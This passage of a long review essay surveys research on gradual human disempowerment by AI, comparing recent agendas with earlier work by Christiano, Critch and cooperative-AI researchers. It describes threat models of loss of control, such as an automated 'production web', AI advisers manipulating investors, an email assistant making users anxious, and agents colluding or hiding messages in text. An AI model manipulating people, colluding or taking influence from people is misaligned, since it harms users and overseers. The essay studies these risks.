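where $k$ is 1 for a player who kept the money and 0 for one who paid in. Everyone gets 2 if all pay and 1 if nobody does. Paying in costs a player 1 and returns $2/n$, which is 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

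Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude. After playing several games, each user compared results with a random peer, and the better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's choice. In the larger groups, most users ended up with selfish assistants and the population did badly.

The players could not communicate or recognise each other, so they lacked much of what makes cooperation work among people. Willis and colleagues chose these conditions to resemble assistants that share an online service with a usage limit, where each assistant notices the others only because the service slows down. They present their result as what imitation leads to when no institution exists to prevent it, not as a forecast.

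Unequal power also makes cooperation harder. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) added one dominant agent to groups that shared a resource, and the groups' survival rate fell by 64.9% on average across eleven models. Each game had four agents and twelve rounds, so the study is a useful test of the models but weak evidence about governments.

Douglas is most interested in culture, meaning which ideas spread among AI systems and whether groups of them can escape bad but stable situations. Researchers have studied a simple version with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) recounts that AI populations settled on some names more often than others even when the individual agents had no initial preference, and that small committed minorities could overturn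 an established name. Critics objected that the models might be reproducing something from their training data. The reply defends the naming game as a standard test whose results researchers can compare with experiments on people.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that agents that act alike do not necessarily share a norm. People on a street may all carry umbrellas because it is raining, without expecting anything of each other. A norm also involves beliefs about what others will do or approve of, and most experiments with AI societies have not measured those beliefs. If an AI company changed its models, a habit that each agent had learned separately might disappear, while a norm might survive because the remaining agents would enforce it.

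Researchers can use AI agents to learn about human societies only if the agents behave like people, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large experiment on humans with AI agents as the players. In one version, 625 players on a grid repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their four neighbours. A player earned 7 from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a neighbour who cooperated, and nothing otherwise.

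The researchers tested nine models, which cooperated at very different rates. They continued with the model closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, so its match to that average partly reflects how they chose it.

| On the grid | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of rounds in which a player cooperated | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Standard deviation between players | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |

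Cooperation fell early and then levelled off among both the people and the AI agents. But the agents were much more alike than the people were, and they reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought some of the results closer to the human ones, but it did not correct how the other agents made decisions.

The missing variety is a serious problem for studying cultural change, because if a small, stubborn minority can overturn a convention, a simulation with too few stubborn people could get the average right and still miss the change. Adding more agents would not solve this. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated opinions spreading through a network of a billion agents, using a less compute-intensive model in place of the language model, but theAI agents' number is not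 evidence that any of them changes its mind as a person would. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations an emerging but still unreliable method. Such simulations are more trustworthy as tests of how AI systems treat each other, because the agents in those tests do not have to represent people.

### Wholes that shape their parts

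Researchers who run these games set the rules and the payoffs, but in a real society, people change the rules, and the rules influence what people want. System-wide alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues also call "ecosystem alignment", tries to address both effects at once. They say nobody yet has a compelling picture of a society that uses highly capable AI while people keep meaningful influence.

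Douglas describes two mistakes, looking only at civilisation as a whole and looking only at its parts. Someone who makes the first may conclude that people *are* civilisation and so cannot lose control of it, or that whatever replaces the present civilisation must be its rightful successor. Someone who makes the second will want to give individuals more power, which ignores how institutions influence them. Douglas wants a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither too strong nor absent.

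He accepts that aligning people with their civilisation sounds like totalitarian brainwashing. A school that teaches children to value free elections and a school that teaches them to obey the ruling party both produce citizens who suit their institutions. A theory of system-wide alignment would have to explain why the first is acceptable and the second is not, without assuming that elections are good.

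Both Douglas and Kulveit think this requires a mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency", meaning agents made up of other agents. A company is an example if it helps to predict the company's behaviour by treating it as having goals, and the same is true of its employees. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, sets out what the theory should be able to do:

- describe the company and the employee with the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory also applies to departments, states and alliances
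- let them hold different beliefs
- represent goals that one level has for another, such as a company's wish for more loyal staff
- eventually, express what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood conflict informally and few people expected mathematics to help. Douglas suggests testing whether the theory can explain why the United States Constitution does not lead to centralised power.

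The most developed result so far covers a small part of this. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a set of probabilities, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. To combine agents into a group, they multiply the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescale the results to add up to one. For two members with equal weight, the group's probability for an outcome $o$ is

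$$P(o)=\frac{\sqrt{P_1(o)\,P_2(o)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ does the rescaling. Suppose the north and south sides of a town must choose one project together.

| | Bus route | Park | Swimming pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| South side | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Town | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |

Each side values an outcome at the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The north side's expected value is −0.358 when outcomes follow its own probabilities and −0.318 when they follow the town's, and the south side gains the same amount. Both gain because the town gives a higher probability to the project they agree about.

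Lee and colleagues prove that members cannot all gain like this when there are only two possible outcomes, but sometimes can when there are three or more. They also prove that members cannot all gain if the group averages their probabilities, which amounts to picking one member at random to decide. A group may gain from joining a larger one while some of its members lose, so the north side could be better off in the town while some of its residents are worse off.

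The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement, since the town and its two sides are the same kind of object. But it describes a single moment, with the members' preferences fixed, so it leaves out how a town changes what its residents want, an influence people miss when they look only at the parts. Lee and colleagues developed the theory to study competing tendencies inside a neural network, and nobody has yet shown that it is useful for understanding a state.

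*Bayesian Holonic Systems* (2025) takes an engineering approach to similar questions. It deals with units that are both wholes and parts, like the subsystems of a power grid or a supply chain. It defines an equilibrium in which the members of each unit choose sensibly and the units' choices are consistent with one another. In its method for finding that equilibrium, members adjust quickly while their unit adapts slowly. The approach may suit a power grid better than a country, because citizens can also try to abolish the country they belong to.

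*Aligning what?*, an undated survey of the area, estimates that only five to ten researchers work on these questions full-time. Greenblatt thinks AI systems could do such research later. Douglas largely agrees. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned, more advanced AI to solve the problem, but he still wants them to try now. Laine is less sure that automated research will help, because these questions lack the clear performance scores that AI systems can be trained to improve.

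### How a wish for company becomes quarterly revenue

Institutions can also lose track of what people want as information moves through them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Duvenaud, gives the example of a person who joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records how much she clicks. Managers see daily active users, advertisers see how many people viewed their ads, and investors see quarterly revenue. Even if everyone does their job well, she can still spend the evening scrolling alone.

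Full-stack alignment means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time. Edelman and colleagues think the usual ways of recording values are too crude for this. A ranking of preferences shows that someone put her career ahead of her relationships, but not whether she was ambitious or under pressure from her family. Written principles, such as those AI companies use to guide their models, can express more, but the model still has to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

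Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would also record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values and shared norms. An assistant that used one might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and has little interest in living as long as possible. They also want to apply the idea to negotiation, markets and regulation. They concede that the work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

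A thick model of value requires someone to decide what counts as a value and what counts as an addiction or a passing fashion. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. This is only partly reassuring, because a poker player might see her hobby as a love of skill and risk and object to a system that classified it as an addiction. Better information about values also doesn't change incentives by itself. A firm that understood its customers' values perfectly could still earn more by dropping oversight.

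*Reframing AI Loss of Control* avoids some of this difficulty by starting from whatever goals people have. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are realistic and not already certain to happen, and to achieve them reliably. This requires:

- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way
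- goals that fit together at different levels and between the people pursuing them.

Under this definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. For example, if people flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges may no longer be able to settle cases. Most definitions of losing control of AI would not cover this, because they are about whether people can still restrain an AI system.

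The paper applies the same four conditions to individuals, organised groups and humanity, so it broadly resembles hierarchical agency. The paper is more useful for diagnosing a failing court than for predicting what two firms will do, since it leaves game theory to future work. It also covers much more than gradual disempowerment, including losses that can be reversed. For example, a court could recover by buying better tools for detecting fakes, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with losses that people cannot reverse.

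### AI that needs a person

A more concrete line of research aims to keep people useful. Douglas wants benchmarks for teams of people and AI, so that developers compete to build systems that work well with a person. He also wants interfaces that let people work closely with AI in more fields, as Cursor does in programming. Such systems are harder to train because it is easier to reward a model for making users think it did what they wanted than for asking a question at the right time, and because tests with real users are expensive.

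A benchmark for human-AI teams would have to report what the person contributes, because developers competing on the team score alone could win by making the person unnecessary. Suppose an AI system alone completes 60% of a set of tasks, and a person using it completes 75%. A year later, the system alone completes 85% and the team 86%. The team's score has improved by 11 points, but the person's contribution has fallen from 15 points to one.

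Drago and Laine give the fullest case for keeping people economically needed. They argue that one AI agent does not have to combine goals, planning, awareness of the situation and action. Developers could build systems that handle some of these and leave the rest to people, who often have unwritten local knowledge. If this kept people valuable for a few more years, governments would have a reason to look after them for longer, voters would have time to react, and more people could acquire a share of the AI economy before their work lost its value.

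They do not expect this to last forever, and they admit that it could increase inequality by raising the rewards for exceptional talent. In April 2025, they expected it to last at least a few years. They cited a trend from the evaluation group METR, which implied that AI systems would take almost seven years to reach 80% reliability on month-long software tasks. They expected AI to take longer to handle tasks that are vague or need a lot of context. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores since then suggests that they may have been too optimistic about freelance work.

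Greenblatt expects such work to prolong people's usefulness only slightly. In a reply to Douglas, he argued that the most effective way to make AI more helpful to people is usually to make it more capable in general, which also makes it better at replacing them, and that useful tools also attract investment. He does not count Cursor as progress against gradual disempowerment.

Douglas replied that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is an especially good time to get important things done, so extending it is valuable even if it ends. He also thinks companies are building fully independent agents partly because they are an obvious target, and that good examples of other products could draw away some of that effort. He hopes that more records of healthy cooperation between people and AI would influence later systems. He conceded that better tools might speed up automation,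 and that Greenblatt could be right.

They disagree mainly about how much anyone can change the direction of the technology. Laine guesses that culture and chance account for closer to 50% than 5% of the race to build independent agents. Another reader of Greenblatt's list doubts this and thinks that replacing a worker would nearly always be worth much more than assisting one. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the employer still has to pay someone for the tenth. Once AI can do that too, the employer saves the entire wage, so AI companies have the most reason to automate the last task.

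This argument is strongest for work that customers buy only for the result. It is weaker where the law requires a person, or where people want one, as many want a human teacher or priest. Research on AI that complements people would be most useful if it showed which jobs require or favor a person, and how many people those jobs could employ.

### Aristocrats and property rights

Historians may already be able to test some of these claims. Douglas expects that property rights will not protect human owners by default, though many people who reject gradual disempowerment assume they will. He complains that existing models tend to take these rights for granted. He wants researchers to find out when property rights, currencies and legal rights have failed, what keeps them stable now, and what would happen if AI systems had them too.

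Duvenaud compared the possible fate of people who own AI systems to the decline of the British aristocracy, which interests Douglas because it was fairly bloodless. A historian could trace aristocrats' land, income, public offices and influence over Parliament separately. If their political influence outlasted their economic importance by several generations, people might have a long time to respond to AI. If the two declined together, a fall in the labour share might come too late to serve as a warning. The comparison is limited because aristocrats who lost their rents could still get jobs, while people replaced by AI might not.

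Technology has also redistributed power before. Drago and Laine cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. This fits the idea that rulers share power with people they need, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits events after they have happened.

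Douglas's list of cases includes the printing press, Japan before and after the Meiji Restoration, and the East India Company's rule in India. It also includes Norway, which has oil but avoided becoming a typical rentier state. Researchers need more cases like Norway's, where people kept their influence although the government could have managed without much of their money. Retired people may be another such case, since most no longer work but politicians in many democracies take great care not to cut their pensions. Researchers could study whether politicians do this because pensioners vote, own homes and savings, or have working children who expect to retire too.

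## How much of this was already proposed in AI governance and cooperative AI?

Many of these questions are older than the phrase "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the slow erosion of human values among the existential risks. An agenda could still add to this literature in three ways:

- *A new mechanism.* It explains a way for people to lose influence that nobody had described.
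- *A new question.* It asks researchers to find out something they weren't already trying to find out.
- *A new ranking.* It gives a reason to treat familiar work as more or less urgent.

### Earlier accounts of a slow loss of control

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe that arrives slowly because AI is best at goals that people can measure. Police can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and an AI system judged on the reports is rewarded for either. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but AI advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a while, people correct such problems with better measures and extra restrictions. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, and countries that slow down fall behind.

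Most of this could have appeared in the 2025 paper, but Christiano presents it as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, or getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. This implies the main remedy is to achieve intent alignment. He also wrote that none of his concerns were novel.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch doubted that aligning individual systems would be enough. In his story, competing companies install AI management software, and managers find that it can do their jobs. Companies that hold back lose business. Automated companies in construction, utilities and raw materials close deals faster, so they start trading mostly with each other. Together they form a "production web" that can run without people. People get cheap goods and generous severance pay. Much later,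 the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up with the companies. Both versions end the same way, because competition favors whoever automates further. He recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, which he does not specify, and designing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

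Critch credits Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe with an earlier idea of this kind, "structural risk", meaning risk that comes from the relationship between parties. He illustrates it with two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if their own AI warning system detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Putting officers in charge of the launch makes no difference if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them a false warning. More accurate sensors would help, but the two countries also need more trust and a way to de-escalate.

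Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, repeated the production web story and made three recommendations:

- Regulators should test and classify algorithms as they do food and drugs.
- One or more institutions should oversee the "algorithmic economy" and check whether people can still shut it down or redirect it.
- Researchers should create a discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

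They also imagined harm on a smaller scale. In one story, a company's email assistant suggests replies, explains them, and learns from which suggestions users accept. Users accept more when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, so over several years the assistant makes a large part of the population anxious and secretive. Sharma and colleagues later found part of this problem in practice, with users giving higher ratings to conversations that had more potential to distort their beliefs or actions.

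### Earlier lists of research

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted 29 technical research directions by how many people and AI systems they involve. Most alignment work dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argued that the world would not stay that way, because anyone who builds a powerful system that obeys one person has a reason to sell copies, and rivals have a reason to imitate it. They therefore wanted researchers to study how many people could use many systems safely before society needed the results.

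They were unsure how badly society would cope without this preparation. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in the "flash crash" of May 2010, different companies' trading algorithms interacted in a way none of their owners intended, and US shares lost over $1 trillion in value within minutes.

Critch and Krueger also described economic displacement. They wrote that humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over companies if those companies could sustain an economy without people, and they called for ways to keep people economically relevant. They wanted society to track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills to detect whether people were becoming weaker or less competent as they relied on AI. However, they limited their work to human extinction and left out futures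 in which people survive without flourishing. It would therefore not cover a world of prosperous people who have permanently lost their influence. The gradual disempowerment paper, which Krueger later co-wrote, does cover such a world.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field to study how people, machines and organisations can improve their joint welfare. They thought AI researchers spent too much effort on games such as chess and Go, in which one side can gain only if the other loses. When machine learning papers cited multi-agent work, around 10–15% of those citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

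Their programme covers understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. Commitments could help the two firms that were each tempted to drop human oversight. Suppose firm A can bind itself to keep oversight if, and only if, firm B does. Firm B then earns $3 million if both keep oversight and $2 million if both drop it, so it keeps oversight. Several US states have similarly promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states promise the same.

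Dafoe and colleagues also discuss trustworthy AI mediators, automated negotiation, the opinion-mapping tool Polis, and "structured transparency", which lets someone use information for one purpose while the rest stays private. These closely resemble the tools Kulveit and Douglas asked for five years later.

### Taxes, oil revenue and inattentive operators

Some precursors have little to do with advanced AI. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments tax robots that replace workers and use the money to pay for jobs such as caring for old people. Kulveit and colleagues propose nearly the same policy, using AI taxes to subsidise human participation in key sectors. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warned in 2018 that AI labour could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property rights.

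The theory of rentier states is older still, dating back at least to a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, which Kulveit and colleagues cite.

*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) adds research on how people supervise machines. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a machine does the routine work and leaves the exceptions to an operator, the operator gets less practice and is less prepared for them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. The list also includes a 2022 essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued that building AI to imitate people encourages employers to replace workers instead of assisting them, which weakens the workers' bargaining power.

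### Each proposal beside its nearest precursor

| Proposal since 2025 | Nearest precursor | Addition | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of human influence | Critch and Russell's checks on whether people can still redirect automated companies | Politics, culture and the links between systems | New question |
| Studies of distorted beliefs and actions in chatbot use | Critch and Russell's email assistant | A definition and data from real conversations | New question, in part |
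| Human oversight and limits on AI | Bainbridge on automation | A reason to involve people even where AI makes fewer mistakes | New ranking |
| Taxes on AI | Taxes on robots | A way to count AI use, and a deadline | New ranking |
| Tools for forecasting, mediation and bargaining | Dafoe and colleagues' research programme | A deadline | New ranking |
| An AI representative for each person | Dafoe and colleagues' pairs of people and AI systems | Comparable quality for everyone, and retraining by outside firms | New ranking |
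| AI that needs a person | Brynjolfsson on replacing or assisting workers | The effect on how governments treat people | New ranking |
| System-wide alignment | Critch and Krueger's research on many people and many systems | Institutions that change what people want | New question |

The indicators that Critch and his co-authors wanted would show whether people were still competent and could still stop the machines. A country could pass both tests even if its elections no longer affected its laws. How much influence people have over each societal system, and how a loss in one affects the others, is a different research question. Fujimoto and Benz treat it as unanswered in military AI. They say that gradual disempowerment in that field still needs a formal framework to define it, and they adopt three of Kulveit's questions: how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, where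 the tipping points are, and how to measure whether a remedy works.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows how such a definition might look for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

$$Dis_t=V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{beh}}_t\big]$$

$V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0)$ is how well she could have done without the adviser, starting from her original situation $x_0$ and judged by her original goals $u_0$. $\mathbb{E}[V^{\text{beh}}_t]$ is how well she can expect to do given how she behaves at time $t$, judged by the same goals. If she could have scored 60 alone and now expects 70, the index is 60 − 70 = −10 and the advice has helped her. If years of reliance reduce her expected score to 45, the index is 15. A numeracy test might not detect this loss. The index does not cover an adviser that changes her goals, a case the paper leaves to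 future work.

*Distorted beliefs and actions.* The email story already included the worry that an AI system might please users while harming them. Sharma and colleagues add evidence on how often that might happen. Their definition of disempowerment also separates harm from deference, so letting Claude choose a train does not count by itself.

Automation researchers wanted human oversight so that operators could step in when a machine failed, which means their case for it weakens as machines fail less. The argument from implicit alignment, that institutions serve people because they need people, applies even to a machine that never fails, so it makes oversight a higher priority.

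The token tax differs from a robot tax mainly in what officials would count. More interestingly, Irwin and colleagues insist on acting early, whereas a conventional supporter of robot taxes could wait until unemployment rose.

On tools, the new agendas again mainly add urgency, along with several experiments that nobody could have run in 2020. The older work also anticipated some of the dangers. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, an AI mediator that many governments use learns to settle small disputes while making their agreements steadily more complicated, until the governments can't manage foreign affairs without it.

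*AI representatives.* Dafoe and colleagues expected that people would have AI agents and that these agents would increasingly cooperate with each other. Greenblatt added the argument that everybody needs an agent about as good as a government's, which makes such agents a political priority. He also described the access to models that outside firms would need to build one.

Brynjolfsson had already connected workers' bargaining power to whether AI is designed to need a person. Drago and Laine extend the argument to states, which they expect to neglect people who no longer bring in revenue. This gives governments as well as unions a reason to care about the design, but the engineering is much the same.

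*System-wide alignment.* Critch and Krueger came close to the idea of hierarchical agency by raising the open question of when an AI system should treat an institution as a single person. They also wanted research on arrangements among many AI systems that would be good for people. But Kulveit and Douglas want to know what happens when institutions shape agents' fundamental preferences. That question is new, at least for cooperative AI, because Dafoe and colleagues deliberately take those preferences as given.

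### Is it repackaging?

The case that the agendas repackage earlier work is strong. Five of the eight rows in the table contain only a new ranking, and none contains a new mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues credit much of the earlier work. They cite Christiano and both reports that Critch co-wrote, and they say that one of the risks in *TASRA* matches theirs. Critch had also kept developing the idea. In a 2024 post about why he worked on AI for healthcare, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and then die out, on top of the risk from other causes.

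*The Veto Variable* (2026) interprets the 2025 paper's mechanism as competition. If that is right, the mechanism isn't new either, because Critch had already described it in his work on the production web. *The Veto Variable* contrasts it with a mechanism of its own, in which people keep their formal authority but lose real influence to one AI system that rationally pursues their welfare. This second mechanism requires neither competition nor a bad ultimate goal.

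The best reply is that the 2025 paper also depends on implicit alignment. Under a single world government with no rivals, Critch's main remedy, less competition, would already be in place. But if AI supplied that government's revenue, police and administration, the government would still have lost its main practical reasons to look after people. This risk follows from the argument about implicit alignment but not from the production web.

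The idea of trade leverage already covered the economy, and the theory of rentier states already covered government revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe their work as generalising earlier studies of separate systems. They add culture, and they argue that people's deliberate control over institutions weakens as institutions depend on them less. The mechanism is only modestly new, since it mostly consists of known mechanisms that nobody had combined. The combination still matters, because someone who studied only wages might recommend a basic income and miss a danger that studying oil states could reveal.

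A remedy shifts the burden if it protects people in one system by making them depend more on another that may also stop needing them. This test also applies to older proposals, such as Critch and Russell's for an institution that can monitor how computing and communications systems interact around the world. They suggest that its reports could go to the general public, government agencies, an international non-profit or a professional standards body, but don't choose between them. That choice affects whether the institution would shift the burden. If only one government received the reports, it would gain a detailed view of the world's economy, and citizens would have to trust it to use this on their behalf. Publishing the reports would let rival experts and journalists check the government's conclusions, but criminals could read them too.

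The earlier recommendations do not include a test like this, which gives researchers a specific failure to look for. The test doesn't show which remedy is best, since nearly every remedy gives somebody more power.

### Cooperative AI in 2026

The field that Dafoe and his colleagues proposed has grown, and it has paid more attention to what can go wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when AI systems want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. Conflict happens when they want different things, and collusion when they cooperate in ways that harm others. They also list seven risk factors:

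- information that some agents have and others lack
- effects that spread through networks
- selection pressures, which favour some kinds of agent over others
- unstable dynamics, as in the flash crash
- failures of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, in which a group acts like an agent with goals or abilities that its members lack
- security problems that arise when agents interact.

Of the risks in Hammond and colleagues' paper, selection pressures and emergent agency come closest to gradual disempowerment. But the paper focuses on advanced AI agents, and it notes that an earlier survey had looked at competitive pressure mainly among firms and states. Kulveit's argument is largely about firms and states, and it would hold even if every AI system were a passive tool.

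Some projects could appear in either programme without changing their method, including Willis's simulations of selfish assistants, tests of bargaining between strong and weak agents, and experiments with AI mediators. The two fields also share people. Tomáš Gavenčiak co-wrote the multi-agent report and a mathematical measure of human power, and Kulveit and his co-authors thank him for his help.

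Other projects belong mainly to one programme. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of AI agents for collusion, and it cites work on agents that divide up markets or hide messages in ordinary text. Collusion is central to cooperative AI, but it matters for gradual disempowerment mainly when the colluding agents take influence away from people. A historian who studies why governments protect pensioners, or a statistician who measures how much of a state's revenue depends on its citizens, is working on gradual disempowerment and may never need to consider an AI agent.

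The two programmes can also have opposite goals. Suppose a supplier can fill only one order, either from a shop run by people or from an automated one. Either sale brings in $100 before transaction costs.

| Buyer | Cost of the deal today | Supplier keeps | Cost with binding AI commitments | Supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop run by people | $10 in delays | $90 | $10 in delays | $90 |
| Automated shop | $12 in disputes | $88 | $2 in disputes | $98 |

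Today the supplier sells to the shop run by people. If researchers in cooperative AI find a way for AI systems to make promises they can't break, the automated shop becomes the better customer. The supplier gains $8 and the automated shop gets the goods, so cooperation has improved. But the people have lost their supplier, and the economy is slightly closer to Critch's production web.

Dafoe and colleagues recognised that cooperation can harm those it leaves out, but they expect large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate to benefit most people, because the gains from cooperation add up while improvements in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would question whether the improvements will be widely shared, since AI systems may become much better at cooperating with each other than people are at cooperating with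 anyone. A team testing a new way for AI agents to make commitments could check whether people are left out by adding human buyers to the experiment and recording how many still get a deal.

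## Should alignment researchers change their priorities, and have they?

The researcher Tom Davidson likes much of the gradual disempowerment paper but doubts that the problem should be a separate priority for researchers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes from a couple of days' reading, he argues that the most convincing versions of the problem either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, with a few people controlling everyone else. Researchers already work on both. He thinks all people could lose their influence even after alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe. Kulveit and one of his co-authors replied in the comments.

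### Income without control

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, which AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can copy AI workers so cheaply. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50%. He therefore expects great inequality among people, with capital owners still in charge.

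Kulveit answers that ordinary investors may struggle to own the right companies while technology is transforming the economy, and that property and taxes both depend on the state. He adds that people can receive an income in name only. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traces back to customs collectors of about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend it, but he now has very little say.

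Davidson replied that property already depends on the state and asked what would change. A commenter who answered for Kulveit pointed out that someone who loses her savings but can still work does not starve, while someone who loses the pension she lives on might. This shows that people would have more to lose if property rights failed, but not that such a failure would be more likely.

The same commenter observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That has begun to change, since Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. People who buy its shares could collect part of the profits from AI. But the share structure gives public shareholders almost no control over what the company does, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

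Davidson suggests that governments use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At a return of 5% after inflation, a person with $600,000 could live on $30,000 a year without depending on a new payment in every budget. But if she spent all her returns while the rest of the economy grew by 5% a year, her share of total wealth would fall by more than three-quarters in 30 years. The scheme protects her from absolute disempowerment, as long as the state honours it, but does little about relative disempowerment.

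### Who decides what people want

Davidson expects people with most of the money to keep control of culture even if AI systems produce nearly all of it, because producers need customers. If some content harms its audience, Davidson expects others to see the harm and copy people who are flourishing instead.

Kulveit objects that economists usually take preferences as given, whereas culture creates them. He claims that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence right-wing discussion in the United States, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. The example is anecdotal, but it illustrates how someone with almost no money could shape what a very rich person wants.

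Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that make culture. The commenter standing in for Kulveit then asked why people already produce clickbait. An owner who wants money or influence can use an AI system to manipulate an audience, and competing owners will do the same.

AI could also make human interests easier to defend. Another commenter cites Voltaire, whom the court of Louis XVI read despite his hostile opinions because no writer on its own side was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, groups that fund only 1% of the AI systems producing content might still make content as engaging as everyone else's. This would help only if recommendation algorithms gave that content a fair chance of reaching people.

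### Presidents, chief executives and kings

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the US and Chinese governments would lose power. If alignment is solved, each of them can ask a truthful AI system whether current policy will end in disaster. They also have a good chance of cooperating because they deal with each other repeatedly, like the two firms deciding whether to keep human oversight.

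Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and he expects institutions to align their AI systems with their own interests. If the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials may come to approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to fight. Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the systems' goals.

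The co-author offered two reasons why leaders might fail to act. First, a leader might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and letting an AI system do as it pleases with his domain afterwards. The deal would give him an advantage now, which would put pressure on more patient rivals to do the same. Second, leaders who want to cooperate may disagree over how to divide the benefits. If two countries would together gain $100 billion by slowing down, one may insist on an equal split and the other on 80%, and they may end up with nothing.

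Kulveit also used the British monarchy to show that formal power can outlast real power. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown. Their power also passed to other people, so the example supports the claim that a ruler can become a figurehead but is weak evidence that everyone could.

### What "aligned" means

Much of the dispute depends on how good an AI system has to be to count as aligned. Kulveit means a system that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad".

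| What AI systems do | Kulveit's view | Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Seek power for themselves | People may lose control quickly, before gradual disempowerment matters | This is the familiar problem of AI takeover |
| Do what their developers want | Gradual disempowerment can still happen | Gradual disempowerment worries him much less than power-seeking AI |
| Do what humanity would want after careful thought | Gradual disempowerment would no longer be convincing | The threat disappears |

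Suppose a developer asks an AI system to keep people on a website for as long as possible, and it succeeds by making them angry at their neighbours. The system is aligned under the developer's definition but not under the most demanding one, so two researchers could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether misalignment caused it.

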